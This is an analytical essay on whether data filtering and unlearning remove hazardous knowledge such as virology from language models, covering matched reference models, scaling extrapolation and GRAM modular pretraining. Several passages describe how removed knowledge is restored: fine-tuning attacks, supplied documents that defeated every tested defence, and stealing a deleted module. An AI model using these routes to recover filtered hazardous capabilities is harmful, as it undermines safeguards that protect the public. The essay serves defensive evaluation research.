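A large model might also work out facts that were not in its training data. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models combined scattered information from training into general knowledge, and they ask whether unsafe abilities could emerge from data that passes a filter. Much hazardous knowledge can be derived from ordinary science and experiment, which is how scientists first discovered it. Frontier models reason far better than any model in the filtering experiments, so those experiments give little evidence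 of how much filtered-out knowledge a frontier model could reconstruct.

Rathi and Radford reply that a model that has to reason at length about a forbidden subject gives monitoring systems more text to inspect, so filtering would still make misuse easier to catch. This works only for a model behind a developer's interface, because nobody can enforce monitoring on an open model running on an attacker's own computer.

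Reconstructing omitted knowledge through reasoning isn't in itself a defect in a reference model, but it makes it harder to extrapolate from small models to large ones. If large reference models can do this and small ones can't, a trend fitted to the small ones will underestimate how much of that knowledge a large one can produce. Evaluators should therefore test each model with and without reasoning before it answers, and report the two results separately.

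Facts in the prompt cause a similar problem. O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test showed that filtered models can use facts they never learned in training. An attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied documents defeated every defence in that study, including circuit breaking. Models with search tools can find such documents themselves. A commenter replying to an online summary by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues argues that filtering still helps, because a developer can inspect what goes into the prompt, and a model that must first process millions of tokens of virology needs more compute than one that has already learned the subject.

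Both points are fair, but they concern filtering as a defence. Evaluators need to test a model without search or supplied documents to support a claim that it lacks knowledge, but with them to support a claim that it is safe to release. A small reference model helps much less with the claim about safety than with the claim about knowledge, because it may fail to use a document that a frontier model would understand easily.

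Some abilities don't appear in small models. No 1-billion-parameter model can plan a long laboratory project, so a matched pair of that size can't show whether filtering would keep a larger model from learning to do so. A more sensitive measure sometimes helps. In DataDecide, small models' accuracy on two programming tests did not predict which dataset would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model. When Magnusson and colleagues used the probability of the correct answer instead, about 80% of the predictions were right. The same change did not help on two mathematics tests. Researchers therefore have to check for each task whether small models' results help predict a larger model's ability.

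### From medicine to hazardous knowledge

Glarou and Jaggi state that their experiments on medicine do not show that the same trends hold for hazardous capabilities, other domains or larger models. Medicine is far more common in training text than material relevant to biological weapons. When a subject is rare, each document the filter misses is a larger share of what the model could learn about it. Medicine also has many public tests, so filter errors are easier to notice.

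Results from other domains are mixed. Casper and colleagues conclude from published work that filtering gives fairly durable protection when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets a niche topic or a tendency such as toxicity. They also mention an ineffective attempt to filter data for OpenAI's gpt-oss, though developers publish too little detail to tell whether the method or its execution failed. Cybersecurity is still an open question because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

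Roland and colleagues provide the best evidence that the trend isn't peculiar to medicine. The domains they removed totaled about 1% of the size of the general training data, which is closer to how rare hazardous text is. They also kept general scientific papers in the training data and processed them the same way, so the filtered models had already learned the format. The gap widened with model size here too. But the filtered models in that series were trained on virology, so the trend comes from cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The 2- and 5-billion-parameter models also had only one run each.

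Roland and colleagues' own method, which confines knowledge to removable parts of the network, gives a small example of the first premise failing. Its results followed the trend up to 2 billion parameters, but the 5-billion-parameter model did unexpectedly well on the virology it was supposed to keep. They attribute this to settings that interact with model size, and plot their guess at the correct value as a dotted line. They may well be right, but a group that had stopped at 2 billion parameters would not have known that the settings needed changing.

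### Whether results survive post-training

Most published pairs consist of base models, but the lack of post-training arguably matters little. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, so later training shouldn't restore missing facts unless its data contain them.

Post-training can reintroduce those facts. The old-text model talkie learned to follow instructions from examples taken from historical etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, because ordinary instruction data would have taught it about the modern world. Its reinforcement learning then used a language model as a judge. A judge trained on the missing material could reward answers that contain it, so a developer should also check what post-training rewards.

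Post-training can also affect filtered and unfiltered models differently. Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-removal model refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and ordinary questions about as often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. An evaluator who saw only those refusals could mistake them for ignorance, or think filtering had damaged the model's general ability.

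Roland and colleagues say they do not know whether instruction tuning and reinforcement learning would strengthen or weaken the separation they found. The most direct check is to give at least one matched pair the same post-training as the product, then repeat the tests. If the gap between the two models hardly changes, the other pairs in the series can remain base models. This check does not cover skills that only a much larger model gains from reinforcement learning.

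### A worked extrapolation

Suppose a developer unlearns virology in a 70-billion-parameter model and claims that the knowledge is gone. The unlearned model regains the original model's virology performance after fine-tuning on 20 million tokens of virology papers. The numbers in this example are invented. No reference model of this size exists, so nobody knows how many tokens one would need to reach that performance.

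That is the only number to extrapolate. The developer has measured the unlearned model at full size, so there is no need to assume that unlearning works the same way in small models. Matched pairs exist at 0.5, 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters, with the same filter and the same number of tokens per parameter as the large model. Their reference models have these relearning costs:

| Reference model | Tokens needed | Use |
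|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 40 million | Fit |
| 1B | 60 million | Fit |
| 3B | 95 million | Fit |
| 7B | 120 million | Held back to test the prediction |

Let T be the relearning cost in millions of tokens and P the number of parameters in billions. A straight line through the logarithms of the three smaller results gives

T = 57.3 × P^0.477

The formula predicts 145 million tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model, 21% more than the measured 120 million. The evaluator should choose the formula before seeing the result and report the error. Because the formula has two constants fitted to only three points, a conventional 95% interval would run from just over a quarter of the prediction to almost four times it, so the test on this fourth model is more informative than the interval.

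An error of 21% is small enough to continue. Refitting with all four models gives

T = 56.7 × P^0.414

and a prediction of 330 million tokens at 70 billion parameters. On the logarithmic scale, the 95% prediction interval is

log T ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/S)

where n is the number of models, x is the logarithm of the target size, x̄ is the average logarithm of the sizes in the fit, S is the sum of their squared distances from that average, and s is the typical scatter around the line. With base-10 logarithms, s is 0.036 and the square root is 2.13. The multiplier t is 4.30 because four points leave only two degrees of freedom. The interval runs from about 150 to 710 million tokens.

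The unlearned model needed 20 million, which is 6% of the central estimate for the reference model and 13% of the lower limit. The claim that the knowledge was removed therefore looks wrong, even though the reference estimate is uncertain by more than a factor of two in each direction.

The interval accounts for scatter around a straight line but assumes that the line doesn't bend. The prediction for 7 billion parameters was too high, so the line may already be flattening. If the number of tokens needed stopped rising at 7 billion parameters, a 70-billion-parameter reference would need 120 million, which is below the interval but still six times as many as the unlearned model needs. For the claim to hold, the number the reference needs would have to fall sixfold between 7 and 70 billion parameters after tripling between 0.5 and 7 billion. U-shaped scaling could produce that fall, but the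 developer would need evidence for it.

Suppose instead that the unlearned model had needed 200 million tokens. This is inside the interval, so it would be compatible with removal. But the reference might need 700 million, in which case the unlearned model probably kept much of the knowledge. The unlearning method might also just make the model hard to fine-tune. So this kind of extrapolation can show that removal failed much more easily than it can confirm that removal succeeded.

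If the large model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the eight smaller models would cost about $310,000 in chip time at the rates used earlier, compared with $13 million for one full-size reference model. Lourie and colleagues, who tested architectures, recommend using a few well-separated sizes rather than many similar ones, and holding back the largest for validation. This design is also cheaper for a series of matched pairs.

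### What one can claim from each kind of evidence

| Evidence | Reasonable claim | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| One matched pair at one size, in a proxy domain | The method had this effect at this size and in this domain | Whether the effect grows or shrinks with size |
| Two methods compared at one small size, with a gap well above the variation between runs | The better method will probably stay ahead in a somewhat larger model | By how much, and whether the ranking holds at the frontier |
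| Pairs at three or more sizes, with settings tuned at each | The direction of the trend within the tested range | Whether the trend continues far beyond it |
| The same series, with a correct prediction for a held-back larger pair | A numerical estimate with an interval, up to about ten times the largest tested number of parameters | Whether the trend bends or reverses |
| Similar trends in several domains, including rare ones | The trend is not peculiar to one subject | Whether it holds for the actual hazardous material |
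| A pair that has had the product's post-training | The difference survives that training at this size | Skills that appear only in larger models |
| A large unlearned model far below the extrapolated relearning cost of a reference | The method probably left much of the knowledge in place | How much knowledge remains |
| A large unlearned model inside the extrapolated range | The result is compatible with removal | Whether the knowledge is gone or only hard to recover |
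| A matched pair at the size of the product, with the same post-training | A direct comparison with a model that never saw the filtered text | What the filter missed, and what the model can do with search tools |

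## Building a reference alongside a production run

Outside researchers have to judge a frontier model from pairs of models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. A developer can do much better because it already has the data, the training recipe and the cluster. It can get a reference model from the same project in at least five ways. The percentages below are shares of the production run's pretraining compute and exclude filtering and any post-training. "Dual-use" text is text that can serve both good and harmful ends.

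| Option | Extra compute | Main weakness as a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Full filtered twin | 100% | Cost |
| Filtered versions of the small test runs | 1–2% | Results have to be extrapolated |
| Filtered data first, dual-use data last | About 5% | The full model learns the subject unusually late |
| Distillation from an unlearned model | Roughly 80–107% | Errors in the unlearning carry over |
| Modular pretraining | Almost none | The shared parameters also learn from dual-use text |

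A full twin gives the most direct comparison, but it doubles the cost of pretraining and covers only one set of missing subjects. A developer that wanted separate references for virology and cybersecurity would need two twins. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the cost of separately filtered frontier models prohibitive.

The reference model would be easier to justify if it were also a product. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could offer a filtered model to the public and the unfiltered model to vetted users. The developer would then have a matched pair at full size, provided it trained both with the same recipe.

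### A reference at 1% of production compute

Before a large run, developers usually train a series of small models to choose settings and predict the large model's loss. These models can serve as the unfiltered halves of matched pairs, so the developer only has to train the filtered halves.

The production run uses 6PD operations. Dividing both the parameters and the tokens by ten keeps the number of tokens per parameter the same and gives

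6 × (P/10) × (D/10) = 6PD/100

A reference trained with 1% of the compute is therefore a tenth the size of the production model. The costs below assume 41% MFU and $2.95 per GPU-hour, as before.

| Production run | Reference at 1% | Chip cost of the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 70B parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 7B, 1.5 trillion tokens | $130,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOPs, 20 tokens per parameter (913B) | 91B, 1.8 trillion tokens | $2.0 million |
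| 10²⁶ FLOPs, 200 tokens per parameter (289B) | 29B, 5.8 trillion tokens | $2.0 million |

Either of the two larger references would have about 44 times the compute of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model.

A whole series costs little more than its largest member, because halving the size divides the compute by four. References at a tenth, a twentieth, a fortieth and an eightieth of the production model's size need

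1% × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64) ≈ 1.33%

of its compute. Two more seeds for each of the three smaller references would bring the total to about 2%, though the unfiltered models would need extra seeds too.

This leaves a tenfold gap in parameters, as in the virology example above, so these references would also be more useful for refuting a false unlearning claim than for confirming a true one.

The small pairs would also show whether the filter works before the developer commits to the large run. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may otherwise discover a bad filter only at the end of a long run and might then have to retrain from scratch.

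### Filtered data first

A developer could also train its production model on filtered data for most of the run, save a checkpoint, and add the dual-use text at the end. The checkpoint is as large as the production model and was trained without the text that the filter removed.

Rathi and Radford propose something close to this. They argue that because filtering has most of its effect early in training, a developer could teach the dual-use material to a filtered model fairly efficiently afterwards. But their experiment, described earlier, tested the opposite order, with the filter switched on partway through training, so it doesn't show how well a model learns a subject introduced late.

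Roland and colleagues provide better evidence, because they used this order as a comparison for their own method. They trained an 800-million-parameter model on general text only, then fine-tuned a separate copy for each of four dual-use subjects on a mixture of that subject and general text. The copies did about as well on their subjects as models that had the same text mixed in throughout. With four batches of general text for every batch of the subject, the four copies together took about 5% of the training tokens.

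Kyle O'Brien observes that safety researchers often leave out replayed general text when they continue training a model, and then struggle with incoherent output and forgetting.

The saved checkpoint isn't yet a fair reference. Training usually ends by lowering the learning rate, which improves the loss on everything, so comparing an unfinished checkpoint with the finished model would exaggerate the effect of leaving out the dual-use text. The developer should finish the run twice from the same checkpoint, once with the dual-use text and once with more general text in its place. If this last stage is 5% of the run, repeating it adds 5% to the compute, or about $640,000 for the 70-billion-parameter model. A full twin would cost $13 million.

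The result is a matched pair at full size, which is a sound standard for a product trained in this way. It is a doubtful standard for other products because all of the full model's dual-use knowledge comes from the last stage, and knowledge added by late fine-tuning seems easier to remove than knowledge from ordinary pretraining. An unlearning method that passed on this pair might still fail on a model trained on virology papers from the start.

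### Distillation from an unlearned model

In distillation, a new model (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of an existing one (the teacher). Lee and colleagues found that when the teacher is an unlearned model, a freshly initialised student learns the teacher's permitted abilities but not most of its hidden ones. In their experiments with Korean and arithmetic, the students relearned the forgotten material much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

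Starting from scratch is expensive, so they also tried starting from a damaged copy of the teacher:

starting parameters = (1 − α) × teacher's parameters + α × β × random noise

With α at 0 the copy is undamaged, and with α and β both at 1 it is a fresh network. Lee and colleagues kept β at 0.1 and tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.8. They trained each copy until it regained 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain domain or made one pass through the data. More damage made the forgotten material harder to relearn and took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the copy resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and used 60–80% of the compute that retraining needed.

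They measured compute in training steps, however, and a distillation step takes more compute than an ordinary one because the teacher also has to process the text. A teacher of the same size adds a forward pass of 2PD to the usual 6PD, so 60–80% of the steps comes to 80–107% of the operations, and the method saves little or no compute over a filtered run. Its main saving is in labels, which it needed for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, while a filter has to classify every document.

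A distilled model is a poor reference for testing unlearning because the knowledge it lacks depends on how well unlearning worked in its teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU produced a worse teacher than MaxEnt, which trains a model to be as uncertain as possible on the forget domain. The RMU teacher got 62% of the permitted problems right and the MaxEnt teacher 80%, and the RMU student was less resistant to relearning. The stopping rule also lets a student be up to 5% worse than its teacher on permitted tasks.

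There is less evidence on realistic knowledge. Lee and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 2 2B, a small open Google model, with an α of 0.25. The WMDP material became harder to reteach, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame the short distillation, which used text equal to only 0.015% of the original training corpus. A developer that already distils small products from a large model could add an unlearning step beforehand with little extra work. That would be a sensible safeguard, but the developer would still need a filtered model to find out how much knowledge had survived.

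### How modular pretraining works

The fifth option builds the removable knowledge into the production model itself. Roland and colleagues call their version gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). It develops earlier work, including Shilov and colleagues' selective gradient masking. GRAM's first authors work at AE Studio, a software company, and Anthropic collaborated on the project.

Language models consist of a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which compares tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. GRAM adds a small module for every dual-use subject to the feed-forward part of each layer. The original feed-forward part, called the core, is always on. For an input x, the output is

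E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + … + m_N E_N(x)

where E₁ is the core, E₂ to E_N are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. No part of the network chooses which module to use. During training, the label on each batch of text decides:

1. For a batch of general text, the core makes the predictions and learns from its errors. In a fifth of these batches, one randomly chosen module is on and learns too, which accustoms the core to working with or without modules.
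2. For a batch of virology, the core and the virology module make the predictions together. The module always learns from the batch. The core and the other shared parameters, including attention, learn from only half of these batches.
3. After training, the developer switches off or deletes the virology module, and what the module learned goes with it.

The two fractions are the settings for the 800-million-parameter model. In its summary, Anthropic simplifies the second step by describing the general parameters as frozen whenever the model is trained on dual-use text.

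A first test used two million simple children's stories on 48 topics. The model had 26 million parameters and a separate module for each of four topics, including aliens and deadlines. For comparison, Roland and colleagues trained five models on filtered data, one with none of the four topics and four with just one of them each. Given the start of a story in which Samuel hears a strange whirring outside the house, the model with its alien module on wrote about a small glowing alien in the yard. With the module off, it wrote about tiny robots working in the fields.

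The table gives compute ratios, which are the inverse of the slowdown. A ratio of 0.78 means the model does as well as the unfiltered model did after 78% of its training.

| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Unlearning with MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

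GRAM's results are very close to filtering's in every column, while fine-tuning almost completely undid the unlearning. But the test is easy, because a model that has never read about aliens still predicts alien stories fairly well. Most of the words are the same as in other stories, so there was little for any method to remove.

### One 800-million-parameter model in place of five

The next experiment used real dual-use material. The general data was about 16 billion tokens of educational web text, code and scientific papers. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp each contributed about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. Lisp stood in for specialised or proprietary code. Each subject had a module of 49.2 million parameters.

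Roland and colleagues again trained five filtered models, one on general data only and four on general data plus one subject each. A single GRAM model, set to each of the five configurations in turn, had about the same compute ratios as the filtered models on general text, the kept subject and the removed subjects. Together, the five filtered models took five times the compute of the unfiltered model. The GRAM run took no more than the unfiltered one, because Roland and colleagues shortened training slightly to offset the extra parameters.

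They also attacked each model by fine-tuning it for up to 200 passes over half a million tokens of text on a removed subject, and kept the best result. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, but a model that had unlearned the subject with MaxEnt mostly recovered it.

The earlier comparison method, which gives a model its dual-use training last, did as well as GRAM when small sets of added parameters (LoRA adapters) held the new knowledge. But combining four adapters made performance worse on every subject, while turning on all four GRAM modules left virology performance the same as with the virology module alone. Four GRAM modules can therefore give 16 on/off configurations from one run.

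GRAM also worked better than filtering when labels were missing. With half the training data unlabelled, the compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering. The paper's appendix gives the model size for this experiment as 400 million parameters. Roland and colleagues suggest the same explanation as for selective gradient masking. However, they removed the labels at random and leave systematic labelling errors to future work.

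### The series from 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues then trained GRAM models at seven sizes, with about 20 tokens per parameter and dual-use text fixed at 1% of the general data. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and the growing gap described earlier appeared with both methods. They note that here too the larger models are better in absolute terms at the subjects they were not supposed to learn.

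The filtered models in this series were still trained on virology, so Roland and colleagues checked at only one size, 800 million parameters, how closely GRAM imitates a model trained without it.

The 5-billion-parameter GRAM model did too well on virology with the module on, probably because it was trained on too much dual-use text. Large training steps add up the updates from several smaller batches. In the smaller GRAM models, this mixed updates from general text into the modules and weakened them, so Roland and colleagues compensated by training them on three or four times as much dual-use text. For the 5-billion-parameter model, they kept the updates separate but forgot to reduce the extra text.

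A check with one 200-million-parameter model supports this. Separating the updates raised the compute ratio on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 but barely changed the ratio on removed subjects, from 0.70 to 0.69. So the flaw probably distorted the models' knowledge with a module on, and it matters less when they are used as references, with the module off.

### Whether a stripped model can be the reference

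A GRAM model with its virology module removed would be an attractive reference because it has the same size and training history as the production model and adds almost no cost. But it only approximates a model never trained on virology, and there are reasons to doubt that the approximation is close.

The shared parameters learn from a lot of dual-use text. Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter GRAM model on its virology text about three times, and the shared parameters learned from half of those batches. That is about 60 million tokens, counting repeats, while the unfiltered model trained on 40 million. With the module removed, the model still does badly on virology, presumably because the shared parameters learned the subject with the module's help and can't use much of it alone. A short fine-tuning attack didn't bring the knowledge back, but a longer one might show that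 some of it remained.

The stripped model's knowledge of the removed topics also depends on the share of dual-use batches from which the shared parameters learn. When Roland and colleagues raised that share from none to all in the experiments on children's stories, the compute ratio on removed topics rose from 0.69 to 0.89. The ratio for filtered models was 0.78, so GRAM can leave a model with as much knowledge of those topics as filtering does, or with more or less. A developer would need a filtered model for comparison to tell which it had. Setting the share to zero would keep the shared parameters from learning directly from dual-use text, but it lowered the compute ratio on general stories to 0.90.

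The tests also didn't cover the most important configuration, which has virology off and the other three modules on. An evaluator needs a reference like that to judge a claim that a method removed only virology, and none of the five filtered models has that combination of subjects. All the tests measured loss on text, not answers to questions.

A developer could settle most of this with models a tenth of the production size. It would train one GRAM model and one model with only virology filtered from its data, which together would take about 2% of the production compute. It would then strip virology from the GRAM model and fine-tune both models on virology until they match an unfiltered model. If the stripped model needed, say, 80% as many tokens as the filtered one, and the figure was similar at a few smaller sizes, the developer could use the stripped production model as a full-size reference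 and adjust for the difference.

Until someone does this, a stripped model is better for rejecting claims of successful unlearning than for confirming them. Any virology left in its shared parameters should make it relearn the subject faster than a model that never learned it, so it is a lenient standard. An unlearned model that relearns virology much faster than the stripped model has probably kept a good deal of it.

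A developer with a reliable off switch would have little reason to use unlearning. It would instead need to check its claim that the switch works, and for that it would need a filtered model.

Anthropic calls the results preliminary and says that GRAM hasn't been applied to any production model, adding that "we're not sure it ever will be". Roland and colleagues expect that using it in production would take significant effort and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid. Anthropic also says that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate, a problem that affects filtering just as much.

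### What developers disclose and what others have asked for

According to Rathi and Radford, who cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta, most frontier developers use at least basic data filtering for safety. As noted earlier, these documents seldom allow a comparison. Casper and colleagues add that model cards, the reports developers publish with a model, often also omit the compute spent on filtering. Anthropic's 2025 study of filtering weapons-related text is a partial exception.

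Nobody seems to have proposed that developers build filtered reference models and share them. The nearest proposals ask for outside access in general. *AI labs can boost external safety research* asks developers to give outsiders better access to their models, including fine-tuning and internal activity, and to release other research materials. *Model access for third-parties* argues that outside safety researchers and auditors should have the same access as a developer's own staff, and that this should be one of the field's top priorities. *Let's have more partial insiders* argues for giving some non-employees part of an employee's access, which might include model weights, intermediate checkpoints and pretraining data.

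An evaluator of an unlearning claim would need only fine-tuning access to the unlearned model, the original and the reference to measure how much fine-tuning each needs to acquire the hazardous knowledge. The developer could run these jobs on its own computers. To judge the reference, the evaluator would also need a sample of what the filter removed and what it let through.

### Objections from secrecy, hazard and cost

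A developer might object that a small matched pair made with its production recipe would give away much of the recipe. That is a good reason not to publish the weights, but the developer could still give outsiders access under contract. It could also publish a few numbers, such as the share of text removed, the forget loss of both models at each size, and the number of tokens each reference needed to relearn the subject. Readers would learn little from these numbers about how to build a better model.

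Small research groups may find it hard to earn the trust that contracts require. O'Brien, who now runs the non-profit lab Geodesic Research, has asked whether outside organisations should invest in formal security certification so that developers will let them work with private models. O'Brien was also unsure how much such groups should plan their computing around access they may never get.

The information hazard is smaller than it first appears, because the developer has built the more dangerous model of the pair anyway. The project mainly adds the collection of removed documents, which an attacker could use as a textbook, and measurements of how easily the knowledge can be restored. A developer can keep the documents private and show the measurements to evaluators first.

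With modular pretraining, anyone who had the stripped model could regain the dangerous knowledge by stealing one module, which at 800 million parameters is about a twentieth of the network. Roland and colleagues found that gradually turning a module back on restores the removed ability up to the unfiltered model's level. A developer that released a stripped model openly would have to guard the deleted modules as carefully as a whole unreleased model.

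Cost is a serious objection to training a full twin, but much less so to training a small reference. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs used about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. A reference trained with 1% as much compute as those runs would therefore have used about a thousandth of the total. Staff time and a place in the queue for chips may matter more to a developer than the cost of the chips.

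Compute is a tighter limit for outside groups. In early 2026, a Deep Ignorance researcher wrote in a forum comment that EleutherAI and Geodesic Research wanted to study how filtering scales with model size but lacked the compute. The researcher hoped to start that year, perhaps in the second half, and said a study of this kind from Anthropic would be very welcome. Roland and colleagues' paper, which followed in July, partly provides this, though its largest model is smaller than the Deep Ignorance models.

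Neither EleutherAI nor Geodesic seems to have published a scaling study of filtering since. O'Brien and others filtered almost all discussion of AI out of the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model to see whether it would behave better. The improvement was modest, and adding invented stories of well-behaved AI helped far more. The study measured behaviour at only one model size, so it provides little evidence about missing knowledge.

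Public compute is one remedy for the shortage, and some is already available. In a funding appeal on Manifund, a charitable grants site, Geodesic reports about $500,000 worth of H100 time from the UK AI Security Institute for the first quarter of 2026. Geodesic says its bottleneck is staffing, not compute, so the shortage may have eased or may have applied only to the filtering project.

At the prices used here, training compute-optimal pairs at four sizes up to 7 billion parameters, with three seeds of each model, would cost a little under $100,000 in chip time. A single compute-optimal pair at 30 billion parameters would cost about $440,000, nearly the whole allocation, and each model would still use only about a thousandth of the compute of a run of 10²⁶ FLOPs.
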